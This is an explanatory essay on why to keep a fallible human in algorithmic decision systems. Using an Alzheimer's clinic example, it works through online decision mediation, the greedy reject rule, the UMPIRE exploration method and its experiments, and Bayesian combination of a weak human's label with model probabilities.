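# Why keep an imperfect human in a decision system that could rely on a model or an expert alone

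## The human, the model, the expert and the mediator

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision that an algorithm makes or helps to make. Hospitals, courts, benefits agencies, armies and online platforms all have such people. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law treats them, reports that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Keeping a person in the loop is easy to defend when that person is better at the task than the algorithm, harder when the algorithm makes fewer mistakes, and harder still when a more skilled person could take the case instead.

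In a clinic that looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease, for example, a junior clinician sees patients one after another and labels each as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia, but is often wrong. The clinic also has a machine-learning model that can label each patient from the same data, and a senior doctor who is far more accurate but has time for only a few full examinations. One label has to go into each patient's file.

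Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) use this task as their running example in *Online Decision Mediation*. They presented the problem in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and most of the vocabulary here follows theirs. The junior clinician is the front-line human, who gives a first, fallible answer on each case. The senior doctor is the expert. The mediator is a procedure that takes in the patient's data and the junior clinician's answer, then picks one of three options. It can accept the junior clinician's label, intervene by replacing it with the model's label, or request that the senior doctor examine the patient and settle the matter.

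Accepting has no cost. Intervening has a fixed intervention cost, for the trouble of making the junior clinician reconsider, and requesting has a request cost, for the senior doctor's time. Jarrett and colleagues assume that the request cost is larger. The model's only feedback is the expert's label, which it gets only when the mediator makes a request. If the mediator accepts or intervenes, nobody finds out whether the patient's label was right, and the model learns nothing from that patient.

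This set-up makes two simplifications that matter later. First, the expert's label is correct by definition, so the senior doctor is never wrong, though consulting one can be expensive. Second, an intervention in the mathematics replaces one label with another, whereas in the practical uses that Jarrett and colleagues list, the mediator only makes recommendations. When a junior employee signs off on a batch of products, it recommends a re-inspection, and when a user of a social network reports a post, it recommends that the user classify the post again. A recommendation works only if a person follows it, which Jarrett and colleagues list among the limits of their analysis.

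### Three ways to run the clinic

The clinic could let the model label every patient. It could send every patient to the senior doctor until that doctor's hours run out. Or it could keep the junior clinician as the first step, followed by a mediator.

To find out what the junior clinician contributes, one has to compare the mediated clinic with the same system minus the junior clinician. Comparing it with the model alone is not enough, because the clinic may do better only because it can consult a senior doctor. Jarrett and colleagues remark that their method also runs without an imperfect human, with the machine making the decisions and referring selected cases to the expert.

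Jarrett and colleagues do not argue at length for keeping a fallible person in the system, nor did they set out to. They assume that fully autonomous diagnosis is often ethically unacceptable and that a person must often be responsible for a decision. They therefore take a fallible front-line decision-maker as given and ask how to make the best use of the person, the model and the expert.

### Probabilities, losses and shared mistakes

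A model of this kind can give a probability for each possible answer instead of a single label. For one patient, it might give 0.6 for cognitively normal, 0.3 for mildly impaired and 0.1 for at risk of dementia. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers turn out to be right. Of all the patients to whom the model gives 0.6 for "normal", about 60% should be normal. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, and a model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one patient from another, for example if it gives every patient the clinic's overall proportions.

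Probabilities can be turned into decisions using expected loss, the average penalty a choice would bring if the probabilities are right. Suppose every wrong label carries a penalty of one point. Calling the patient normal then has an expected loss of 0.4, mildly impaired 0.7, and at risk 0.9, so "normal" is the best label. Now suppose that missing a patient at risk of dementia carries a penalty of eight points, while every other mistake still carries one. "Normal" now has an expected loss of 0.3 + (0.1 × 8) = 1.1, "mildly impaired" has 1.4, and "at risk" has 0.9. The best label is now "at risk", though nothing about the patient has changed. The eight-point penalty is a judgement about how bad a missed case is, which brain scans cannot determine.

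Jarrett and colleagues use the simpler version, in which all mistakes are equally bad. They add the intervention and request costs to the expected error, call the total the system risk, and design the mediator to keep it low over the whole stream of patients.

None of this yet tells us whether two fallible judges are better than one. That depends heavily on whether they fail on the same patients. Imagine a hundred patients, of whom the junior clinician mislabels thirty and the model twenty. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

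| How the mistakes fall | Both wrong | Junior clinician right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The junior clinician also mislabels every patient the model mislabels | 20 | 0 |
| The mistakes are independent | 6 | 14 |
| The two never mislabel the same patient | 0 | 20 |

Errors are independent when a mistake by one party makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They are positively correlated when the two tend to go wrong together. The right-hand column shows the opportunity, which is the share of cases in which the human is right and the model is wrong. It ranges from zero to 20% even though both parties' accuracy stays the same. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy alone does not guarantee that a combination will help, because the correlation between the parties' errors also matters. There is reason to expect some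 correlation, because people and machines may draw on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes of research. This would be true of a junior clinician who learned the diagnostic criteria from the textbooks behind the model's training labels.

An opportunity to correct the model becomes a gain only if somebody can tell when the junior clinician is right. In the independent case, the junior clinician is right on fourteen patients whom the model mislabels and wrong on twenty-four whom the model labels correctly. A clinic that sided with the junior clinician in every disagreement would make all thirty of the junior clinician's mistakes.

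With three labels, both parties can be wrong about a patient and still disagree. For example, one may answer "normal" and the other "mildly impaired" when the correct label is "at risk". Noticing the disagreement can help such a patient, even though choosing either answer would be wrong.

Complementarity is the name for success: the combined system does better than the human alone and better than the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) writes the condition for a person with AI assistance as

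L(human with AI) < min{ L(AI), L(human) },

where L is the expected loss. This is a stricter test than it may sound. If the model's help brings the junior clinician from thirty mistakes down to twenty-five, the junior clinician has plainly benefited, and the clinic would still do better with the model alone at twenty. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* keeps the two results apart by calling an improvement on the unaided person augmentation and an improvement on both parties synergy.

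*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes in its definition of complementarity the possibility that a team reaches an answer neither member started with. A junior clinician who began with "normal" might settle on "mildly impaired" after seeing a model's "at risk" and the reasons for it. A mediator that only chooses between labels already given cannot reach that answer without calling the senior doctor. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats a sensible rule from earlier work, that the source of complementarity should be named before complementarity is assumed. The source could be different information, different objectives, a different model of the world or a different range of possible outputs, but "the human adds judgement" is too vague to count as one.

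### What "in the loop" can mean

The phrase "in the loop" covers at least five different jobs, and an argument for one often does not support another. *Humanwashing* (2026) contrasts being kept in the loop by a friend, who tells you things, with a control loop in engineering, which controls something. A clinician who receives a copy of every label is in the loop in the first sense.

The junior clinician in the mediated clinic is a first decider, who looks at the patient and commits to a label before the mediator acts. That label stands unless the mediator replaces it. The case for having a first decider depends on whether the information they supply adds to what the model already has.

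The person with the last word sees the model's answer and may override it with another. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to needless and possibly harmful care, but overriding it means paperwork and explanations, and liability if the tool turns out to be right. Besides the endocrinologist's skill with ultrasound, it matters whether people override the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone, and whether anyone has put them in a position to do so. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability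 to intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two kinds of final say. Under a sign-off rule, no label takes effect until the clinician approves it. Under a veto, the label takes effect unless the clinician stops it. The two may look much the same on a screen, but if a tired clinician does nothing, every label is held up under the sign-off rule and none is under the veto. The junior clinician who decides first in the mediated clinic is also necessary to the process, since the mediator waits for their label, but has no power to stop the model's label from standing.

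A second reader gives an answer on the same case without seeing the other answer, and the clinic compares the two. The clinic never acts on the second reader's answer alone. The arrangement depends on independence, which Baum and Laux test by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the machine. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the rest of a case passes this test, unlike a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. Their most awkward example is an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that they have adopted its way of identifying danger. That clinician can still overrule the system, but may well miss the same dangers it does.

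Someone who acts as a trigger for expert review need not know the right label. If the model labels a patient "normal" and the junior clinician thinks something is off, sending the patient to the senior doctor is useful even if the junior clinician's own guess was also wrong.

Finally, there is the owner of the goal, who decides that a missed case of dementia carries a penalty of eight points rather than one. The owner might be the patient, the clinic's director or a legislature, and doesn't have to see individual cases. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it, though a person can still set the braking's sensitivity beforehand.

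One person often holds several of these jobs, and the jobs can conflict. A junior clinician who gives the first answer and later reviews the outcome is partly reviewing their own work. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem and suggest that where the front-line person cannot be independent, someone higher up who reviews the overall pattern of decisions should be.

### Better decisions and other reasons

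Two 2026 articles in medical journals question the human's role in decisions made with AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, asks "Why do we still keep humans-in-the-loop?" and sets that question against what medical informatics calls its fundamental theorem, that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. Despite its name, the theorem is an unproven maxim, and it amounts to assuming that humans and computers complement each other in every case. In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), published in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection.

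In August, an essay in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argued that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors who use AI. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". The disagreement is partly about different things, because the essay is about performance on cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, while Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole of practising medicine. He could be right about that even if the essay is right about every task it lists.

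A person may make the decisions better, or may be worth having for some purpose other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to fill, only some of which are meant to improve performance. A person may correct the algorithm or keep things going when it breaks down. But a person may also give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those it affects, take the blame, stand in for human values, slow the process down, link the system to its users, or keep a job. Crootof and colleagues note that a regulator may want a human in the loop even if performance suffers.

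The distinction is not perfectly clear. Crootof and colleagues count correcting bias as a corrective role, yet their example is an output that may be statistically accurate and still run counter to social values. Whether correcting such an output improves the decision depends on what the owner of the goal included in the loss.

Still, the two kinds of reason depend on different evidence. If removing the junior clinician lowers the clinic's expected loss, with every kind of loss included, then the claim that the junior clinician improves its decisions is false. A claim about dignity or accountability can still hold, but keeping the clinician then means mislabelling more patients, and whoever makes the claim should be willing to say how many.

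## How a mediator chooses between them

Whether the junior clinician improves the clinic's decisions depends partly on the procedure for choosing whose label to use. Jarrett and colleagues describe one such procedure in enough detail to work through by hand. It addresses a problem they call online decision mediation, which is hard because the clinic has to learn when its model is reliable while it is already labelling real patients.

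### Learning on the job

Patients arrive one at a time, and the clinic has to decide each patient's label before seeing the next. It learns the senior doctor's label only by asking for it, so the model's training set consists of the patients the senior doctor has labelled. The training set starts with one example of each label.

Most machine-learning systems go through a training period, in which mistakes cost nothing, before anyone tests them. Here losses count from the first patient. Jarrett and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the clinic's total system risk minus that of an ideal mediator:

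Regret after n patients = Σ (clinic's system risk − ideal mediator's system risk), summed over the n patients.

The ideal mediator has a model whose probabilities match the senior doctor's answers exactly, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected cost for each patient. It still has some losses, because two patients with identical data can have different diagnoses. Regret is only the additional loss to the clinic from having to learn.

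Jarrett and colleagues assume almost nothing about the junior clinician, not even that the person's habits stay the same from month to month. The clinic therefore needs no record of how often the junior clinician has been right, but without one the mediator cannot distinguish a good junior clinician from a bad one.

### The greedy rule

Suppose for now that the model is finished and will learn nothing more. The best the mediator can do is to compare the expected costs of its three options for the patient at hand and take the cheapest. This is the greedy rule, and the costs are:

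- accept: 1 − p(human's answer)
- intervene: 1 − p(model's top answer) + intervention cost
- request: request cost

Each p is a probability from the model, so 1 − p is the model's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong. A request has no such term because the expert is right by definition.

The rule derives from one C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) state it for any number of labels in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*. If the penalty for declining is a fraction α of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should give its top answer when that answer has a probability of at least 1 − α, and decline otherwise. With α at 0.2, it would diagnose an illness when it is at least 80% confident and otherwise recommend further tests. Jarrett and colleagues add a third option,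 leaving a person's answer alone.

Take a patient to whom the model gives 0.52 for cognitively normal, 0.44 for mildly impaired and 0.04 for at risk of dementia. Let the intervention cost be 0.1 and the request cost 0.6. The mediator's choice then depends on what the junior clinician wrote down:

| Junior clinician's label | Accept | Intervene | Request | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Accept |
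| Mildly impaired | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Accept |
| At risk | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Intervene |

In the middle row, the junior clinician disagrees with the model, and the junior clinician's label stands because overruling someone carries a penalty, not because anyone has judged the clinician more likely to be right. By the model's own figures, replacing the label with "normal" gives a loss of 0.48 before the penalty, against 0.56 for accepting it. That difference of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for overruling. Without the penalty, the model's label would stand.

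The mediator turns to the senior doctor when a request costs less than either accepting the junior clinician's label or intervening with the model's top label. With these costs, the junior clinician's label must have a probability below 0.4 and the model's top label a probability below 0.5. Suppose the three possible labels for a patient have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the junior clinician chooses "mildly impaired", which has probability 0.35. Accepting and intervening both cost 0.65, so the mediator makes a request at 0.60.

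Jarrett and colleagues write that they set the request cost a little below m/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels, but the fraction is almost certainly upside down. The published conference version has the same fraction. With three labels it comes to 1.5, and since accepting a label can never cost more than 1, the mediator would never call the senior doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that declining to answer can only be worthwhile up to a cost of (m − 1)/m, because the most likely of m labels always has a probability of at least 1/m. (An intervention cost raises the limit slightly when the human and the model disagree.) With three labels the limit is about 0.67, and Jarrett and colleagues use a request cost of 0.6, a little below it, in their three-label synthetic task. With two labels the limit is 0.5, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*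 (2020) keeps its rejection cost between 0 and 0.5.

A request cost of 0.6 also means that one examination by the senior doctor is as bad as 60% of a wrong diagnosis, which a clinic might not like. Some related work does without this exchange rate. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) counts mistakes and abstentions separately and works out which combinations a system can achieve. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) limits the share of cases that the system may get wrong, then keeps the number of queries as low as it can within that limit. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies the same trade-off between wrong predictions and requests for labels. In all three, the system either answers or asks for the label, and nobody like the junior clinician gives an answer first.

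### What the junior clinician is worth under this rule

The greedy rule uses the junior clinician's label only to pick out one of the model's probabilities, never as evidence about the patient. The model computes those probabilities from the patient's data alone, so if the junior clinician examines the patient above and writes "at risk", the probability of "at risk" stays at 0.04.

A consequence follows that Jarrett and colleagues do not state. Let q be the probability the model gives to the junior clinician's label, and p the probability it gives to its own top label. The lowest expected cost for one patient is

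- with the junior clinician: min{1 − q, 1 − p + intervention cost, request cost}
- without the junior clinician: min{1 − p, request cost}

Since q cannot be larger than p and the intervention cost cannot be negative, the second quantity is never larger than the first. Removing the junior clinician therefore never raises the cost used in the rule. For the patient in the table, that cost is 0.48 without a junior clinician and 0.48, 0.56 or 0.58 with one, depending on the label. These figures don't include the cost of the junior clinician's time.

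The clinic incurs an intervention cost only because there is a junior clinician to overrule, so avoiding that cost when the junior clinician is right is not by itself a defence of the arrangement. Jarrett and colleagues say that an intervention cost of zero covers the case in which no imperfect human takes part. At zero, the junior clinician's label stands only when it is the model's top label or ties with it, so it changes nothing.

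Within this framework, greater accuracy cannot justify having a junior clinician. One remaining reason is practical, since someone already does this job and correcting them takes time and goodwill. The other is responsibility, which is a question for law and ethics.

The argument is about the cost the rule counts, which differs from the number of mistakes. For the earlier patient at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the model's label would stand at an expected cost of 0.55 if there were no junior clinician. With a junior clinician who says "mildly impaired", the mediator calls the senior doctor, and the patient is certain to get the right label. The junior clinician's disagreement has prevented a likely mistake, but the request cost of 0.60 was too high under the rule. The disagreement may also have helped train the model. But the clinic could have had the same result from the model alone by setting the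 request cost below 0.55, and a junior clinician who picked labels at random would sometimes have triggered the same request.

It matters more that the probabilities come from the model. In the mathematics of online decision mediation, the junior clinician and the senior doctor look at the same patient data and answer separately. A perfect model would already have extracted all the information the data contain about the senior doctor's answer, so the greedy rule would be right to ignore the junior clinician's opinion. An imperfect model has not extracted everything, and a real junior clinician has also spoken to the patient and noticed things that are not in the file. The obvious fix is to treat the junior clinician's answer as evidence, much as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) corrects the answers its system requests from experts instead of using them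 unchanged.

### Why the greedy rule stops learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is already trained. In the clinic, it starts with three labelled patients and can improve only through requests to the senior doctor. The greedy rule makes a request whenever no label is likely enough, so it gives the model some chances to learn even though it isn't designed to. Jarrett and colleagues call this passive exploration, and it can stop too early.

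Suppose that patients of a certain kind are mildly impaired, but the model has so far been trained on only a few misleading examples and gives them 0.7 for normal and 0.2 for mildly impaired. When the junior clinician agrees with the model, the mediator accepts "normal" at an expected cost of 0.30. When the junior clinician correctly writes "mildly impaired", the expected cost is 0.80 for accepting, 0.60 for a request to the senior doctor and 0.40 for intervening, so the mediator intervenes and replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In both cases the senior doctor never examines the patient. Only the senior doctor's labels go into the training set, so the model never improves on these patients, however often the junior clinician writes "mildly impaired".

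In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) describe the same trap in a system with no front-line human. A large language model answers each query and attaches a confidence level. The system then either releases the answer or sends the query to experts, who are always right. Nobody knows at first how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and only the experts' answers can show it.

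If the model is right 60% of the time at some level, there is a 36% chance that the first two answers the experts check are both correct. A system that estimates accuracy from these checks alone would then put it at 100% and might never send the experts another query at that level, so the overestimate could last indefinitely. If both answers were wrong, the system would put the accuracy at zero but keep asking the experts, and their further checks would correct the estimate.

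For each confidence level, Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the checks so far. This is zero for a level with no checks and rises towards the observed accuracy as checks accumulate, so the system releases more answers without review. They prove that with K confidence levels and T queries, total regret grows no faster than about √(KT), so the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The algorithm accounts for the queue that forms when experts are busy.

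### Why standard exploration methods fail here

Bandit problems, which have a large literature, involve giving up something now to learn something useful. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. One standard method is to pull a random machine now and then. Another, Thompson sampling, is to draw one plausible guess about the payouts and act as if it were true. A third is to favour machines whose payouts are still uncertain.

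All these methods rely on the gambler seeing what each pull pays. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses this kind of feedback, where the system observes the outcome of the action it chose but not what the other actions would have produced. The mediator in the clinic gets less feedback than that, so if it overrules the junior clinician as an experiment, it could cause a real loss without being able to detect it.

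With three possible diagnoses, the mediator has five options: accept, request, or intervene with any of the three labels. The model learns only from requests, so exploring at random would waste four tries out of five, each to some patient's detriment. Favouring uncertain options is even worse. The penalty for a request is fixed and known, so only accepting and intervening are uncertain, and a mediator that favours them makes fewer requests than the greedy rule does.

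A simple remedy is to follow the greedy rule but send a random tenth of patients to the senior doctor. Every such experiment yields a label, but many of the labels will be of little use because the senior doctor will spend as much time on patients the model already handles well as on kinds of patients it has rarely seen.

### UMPIRE

The solution that Jarrett and colleagues propose has the full name "uncertainty-modulated policy for intervention and requisition", or UMPIRE. It keeps the greedy rule and changes one number. When the senior doctor's answer is likely to teach the model a lot, the mediator uses a lower request cost:

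discounted request cost = (1 − κ · g(I)) × request cost

Here I is the expected amount the model would learn from the senior doctor's label for this patient, g is an increasing function of I, and κ sets the size of the discount.

To estimate I, one needs a model that can be uncertain about itself. Instead of a single set of parameters, such a model has a whole distribution of them, all more or less compatible with the labels it has learned from. Drawing from this distribution gives a posterior sample, which is one plausible version of the model with its own probabilities for the patient. With s such samples, p₁ to pₛ, the estimate is

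I ≈ H(average of p₁, …, pₛ) − average of H(p₁), …, H(pₛ), where H(p) = −Σ p log p.

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. I estimates the mutual information between the senior doctor's label and the model's parameters, which is how much learning the label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. With natural logarithms, both are in nats.

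Two examples with two possible labels show what the formula measures. In the first, one posterior sample gives the patient label probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69, while each sample has an entropy of 0.33, so I is about 0.37 nats. In the second, both samples give (0.5, 0.5). The average and each sample all have an entropy of 0.69, so I is 0.

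The averages are identical, so the greedy rule would treat the two patients the same way. For the first patient, though, the versions of the model disagree, and the senior doctor's label would show which of them to trust. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove. For the second patient, all versions agree that the outcome is uncertain. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which another label would not reduce. Calling the senior doctor may still be worthwhile for the second patient's sake, but it would not improve the model.

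The function g turns nats into something comparable with a cost. Jarrett and colleagues prove that one more expert label can be expected to lower the model's error rate by at most

g(I) = 2b(exp(W₀((I − 1)/e) + 1) − 1),

where b is a bound on the size of the risk and W₀ is the main branch of the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). They choose κ so that the discount reaches 100% when I is as high as it can possibly be, which is log m for m labels. With this choice b cancels out. For the patient with two contradictory samples, the discount works out at about 70%, and for the patient with two identical samples there is none.

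The discount can reverse a decision. Suppose a two-label task has a request cost of 0.4, the model's average for a patient is (0.7, 0.3), and the junior clinician chooses the first label. The greedy rule accepts that label because its expected cost, 0.30, is below the request cost. UMPIRE also accepts it if every posterior sample is (0.7, 0.3). But if the average comes from one sample at (0.95, 0.05) and another at (0.45, 0.55), then I is about 0.17 nats, the discount is about 45%, and the request cost falls to 0.22. This is below 0.30, so the mediator calls the senior doctor even though the junior clinician and the model agree on the label.

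When the model has learned from few patients, its versions disagree about almost every patient and the discount on requests is large. As expert labels accumulate, the versions converge, the discount disappears and UMPIRE becomes the greedy rule.

The theory supports the discount only loosely. The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the model can learn from one label, and the actual gain may be far smaller. The formula also ignores the number of patients still to come, although a better model is more useful to a clinic that will stay open for ten years than to one about to close. The theorem also does not bound regret in the way that Saketos and colleagues do for their algorithm. The case for UMPIRE therefore rests mainly on its experimental results.

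The junior clinician does not affect I, which depends on the patient's data and the senior doctor's earlier labels. The discount is therefore the same whether the junior clinician agrees with the model or thinks it is badly wrong.

### The experiments

Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six tasks. One used synthetic data, with points in three categories. The others were detecting signals in gamma-ray telescope data, recognising hand postures from markers on a glove, choosing actions in a lunar-landing video game, diagnosing patients in an Alzheimer's study, and grading lung disease in patients from the UK's cystic fibrosis registry. Each run had 2,000 cases, or 500 for the synthetic task. They repeated every experiment ten times and set the intervention cost at 0.1.

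They simulated the front-line human by changing the true label at random with a probability of one half. All the mediators used a Gaussian process classifier, which supplies the posterior samples that UMPIRE needs.

UMPIRE had lower regret than every competing method on all six tasks. This could be because it asked the expert more often, rather than because the discount is well designed. Jarrett and colleagues therefore built a competitor that makes requests at random, at a rate they adjusted afterwards to follow UMPIRE's over the course of a run. The two ask the expert equally often but differ in which cases they choose.

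They counted three kinds of mediator mistake. An erroneous acceptance lets a wrong human answer stand. An excessive intervention replaces the human's answer where the ideal mediator would have accepted it or asked the expert. An abstention shortfall is a case in which the human and the model were both wrong and the mediator did not call the expert. The table gives the average number per run, with the matched competitor first and UMPIRE second:

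| Task | Erroneous acceptances | Excessive interventions | Abstention shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (500 cases) | 15 → 4 | 23 → 6 | 20 → 6 |
| Telescope signals | 154 → 112 | 122 → 86 | 154 → 112 |
| Hand postures | 21 → 13 | 158 → 67 | 93 → 42 |
| Lunar landing | 102 → 64 | 449 → 343 | 291 → 212 |
| Alzheimer's | 128 → 90 | 211 → 130 | 175 → 125 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 93 → 80 | 198 → 132 | 155 → 119 |

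UMPIRE made fewer mistakes of every kind on every task, so it matters which cases go to the expert as well as how many. The smallest gain, a difference of 13 in erroneous acceptances on the cystic fibrosis task, is about as large as the usual variation between runs.

Comparing the other methods on the Alzheimer's task shows where the improvement comes from. The greedy rule alone made 305 erroneous acceptances in 2,000 patients. Choosing at random among all three options a tenth of the time reduced that to 260, and sending the random tenth only to the expert reduced it to 220. Making most of the random requests early, as the matched competitor does, reduced it to 128, and choosing patients by what could be learned from their labels reduced it to 90. Thompson sampling made 275 erroneous acceptances, little better than the greedy rule, and intervened excessively 603 times, compared with 333.

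UMPIRE's lead was largest when requests carried a high penalty. When the penalty is low, the greedy rule makes many requests anyway, so an added incentive to explore helps less. The lead also shrank as Jarrett and colleagues added noise to the true labels of the synthetic task, because noise makes it harder to separate what the model has yet to learn from what nobody could predict. Early diagnosis is noisy, so a clinic should probably expect a smaller lead than in the synthetic results. It should also expect poor decisions at first, because Jarrett and colleagues warn that a system learning from scratch starts with largely exploratory ones. They suggest giving the model some existing data before it is used with patients.

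The expert in these experiments was the dataset's label or, in the lunar-landing game, another trained program, and its answer always counted as right. If a senior doctor had a habit of missing early dementia, a model that learned the same habit would score perfectly.

The front-line human was also simulated. It never got tired, never saw the model's answer before giving its own, and made mistakes as often on easy patients as on hard ones. That even error rate made its mistakes independent of the model's, which a real clinic cannot count on. The experiments also score each intervention as though the model's label took effect, but a junior clinician might refuse the suggestion.

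Jarrett and colleagues varied the quality of the human. UMPIRE still outperformed the other mediators when the human was wrong nine times out of ten, and also when the intervention cost was zero, which is in effect the clinic without a junior clinician. But these tests only compare mediators with each other, so they don't measure what a clinic gains or loses by having the junior clinician.

The telescope task does give a hint. It has only two labels, so someone who is wrong half the time does no better than chance. The human and the model can both be wrong only by giving the same answer, and every such case the mediator accepts counts as both an erroneous acceptance and an abstention shortfall. UMPIRE averaged 112 of each. Almost every wrong human answer it accepted was therefore one the model would also have given, so it can hardly ever have chosen the human's answer over the model's.

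This is appropriate for someone who guesses at random between two labels. But the Alzheimer's task has three labels, so a junior clinician who is right half the time does clearly better than chance. The clinician's labels contain information about the patients that UMPIRE doesn't use.

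## When a weak human's answer adds information

The mediator uses Bayes' rule to treat the junior clinician's label as evidence about the patient. For each possible label, it multiplies the model's probability for that label by the chance that this clinician would have given the answer they did if that label were true. It then rescales the results to add up to one.

Take the earlier patient, to whom the model gives 0.52 for normal, 0.44 for mildly impaired and 0.04 for at risk. Assume that the clinician is right half the time on all three kinds of patient and that their mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong labels. Assume also that, among patients with the same true label, the clinician's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. The clinician writes "mildly impaired":

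| If the true label is | Model's probability | Chance of writing "mildly impaired" | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Mildly impaired | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| At risk | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

"Mildly impaired" is now the better answer, although the clinician is right only 50% of the time and the model's own answer had a 52% chance of being right.

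If the clinician had instead written "normal" or "at risk", the best label would still be "normal". Adding the probabilities of the ways the mediator can be right gives 0.26 + 0.22 + 0.13 = 0.61, so consulting the clinician raises the expected accuracy on this patient from 52% to 61%.

The greedy rule also accepted "mildly impaired" here, because of the intervention cost. But if the model's probabilities had been 0.58, 0.38 and 0.04, the greedy rule would have replaced the clinician's label with "normal", even though Bayes' rule gives "mildly impaired" a probability of 0.55 and "normal" 0.42.

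Once the mediator treats the answer as evidence, removing the junior clinician can raise the expected cost, which it never does under the greedy rule. With an intervention cost of 0.1 and a request cost of 0.6, the expected cost for the original patient is 0.48 without a junior clinician and about 0.42 with one. Even an answer that is probably wrong can matter. If the clinician writes "at risk", the probability of "normal" falls from 0.52 to 0.50, and calling the senior doctor then has the same expected cost as overruling the clinician.

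### How sure the model can be before the human stops mattering

Let a be the human's accuracy and m the number of possible answers. If mistakes fall evenly on the m − 1 wrong answers, the human's answer beats the model's top answer when

(model's probability for its own answer) / (model's probability for the human's answer) < a(m − 1) / (1 − a).

The left side is the model's odds for its own answer over the human's, and the right side depends only on the human and the task. For the junior clinician, the right side equals 2. The model's odds of "normal" over "mildly impaired" were 0.52/0.44, or about 1.2, which is below 2, so the clinician's answer flipped the decision. The odds of "normal" over "at risk" were 13, so an answer of "at risk" could not have flipped it.

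| Human's accuracy | Limit with 2 answers | With 3 answers | With 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 135 |

With two possible answers, the condition requires the human's accuracy to exceed the model's confidence on that case. With more answers, a weak human can overturn a model whose confidence is much higher than the human's accuracy, because mistakes spread over many labels seldom land on any particular one. This depends heavily on the mistakes being spread evenly. If a clinician writes "mildly impaired" for half of normal patients and half of impaired ones, the label cannot separate the two groups, and the limit for overturning "normal" drops from 2 to 1.

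Now suppose the model gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The odds of "normal" over the other labels are about 11 and 45, far above the limit of 2, so the label stays "normal" whatever the junior clinician writes, and expected accuracy stays at 90%. The clinician will sometimes be right when the model is wrong, but the mediator cannot identify those cases. Only a clinician with accuracy above 85% could switch the label to "mildly impaired". If the model is calibrated and most patients look like this one, a weak human can change the label only in the minority of cases that are close.

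This result applies to choosing a label when all mistakes are equally bad. If the penalty for missing a patient at risk of dementia is eight points, an "at risk" answer from the clinician raises the expected loss of keeping the label "normal" from 0.24 to 0.39. The label still shouldn't change, but the answer would justify calling the senior doctor if the penalty for each request is 0.3.

### Evidence that the combination works

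Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) developed this method in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* to combine a model's probabilities with the answer of a human who gives only a label. They describe the human with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person chooses each label for each true label, so the errors need not be spread evenly across the wrong labels. They recalibrate the model before combining the two, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

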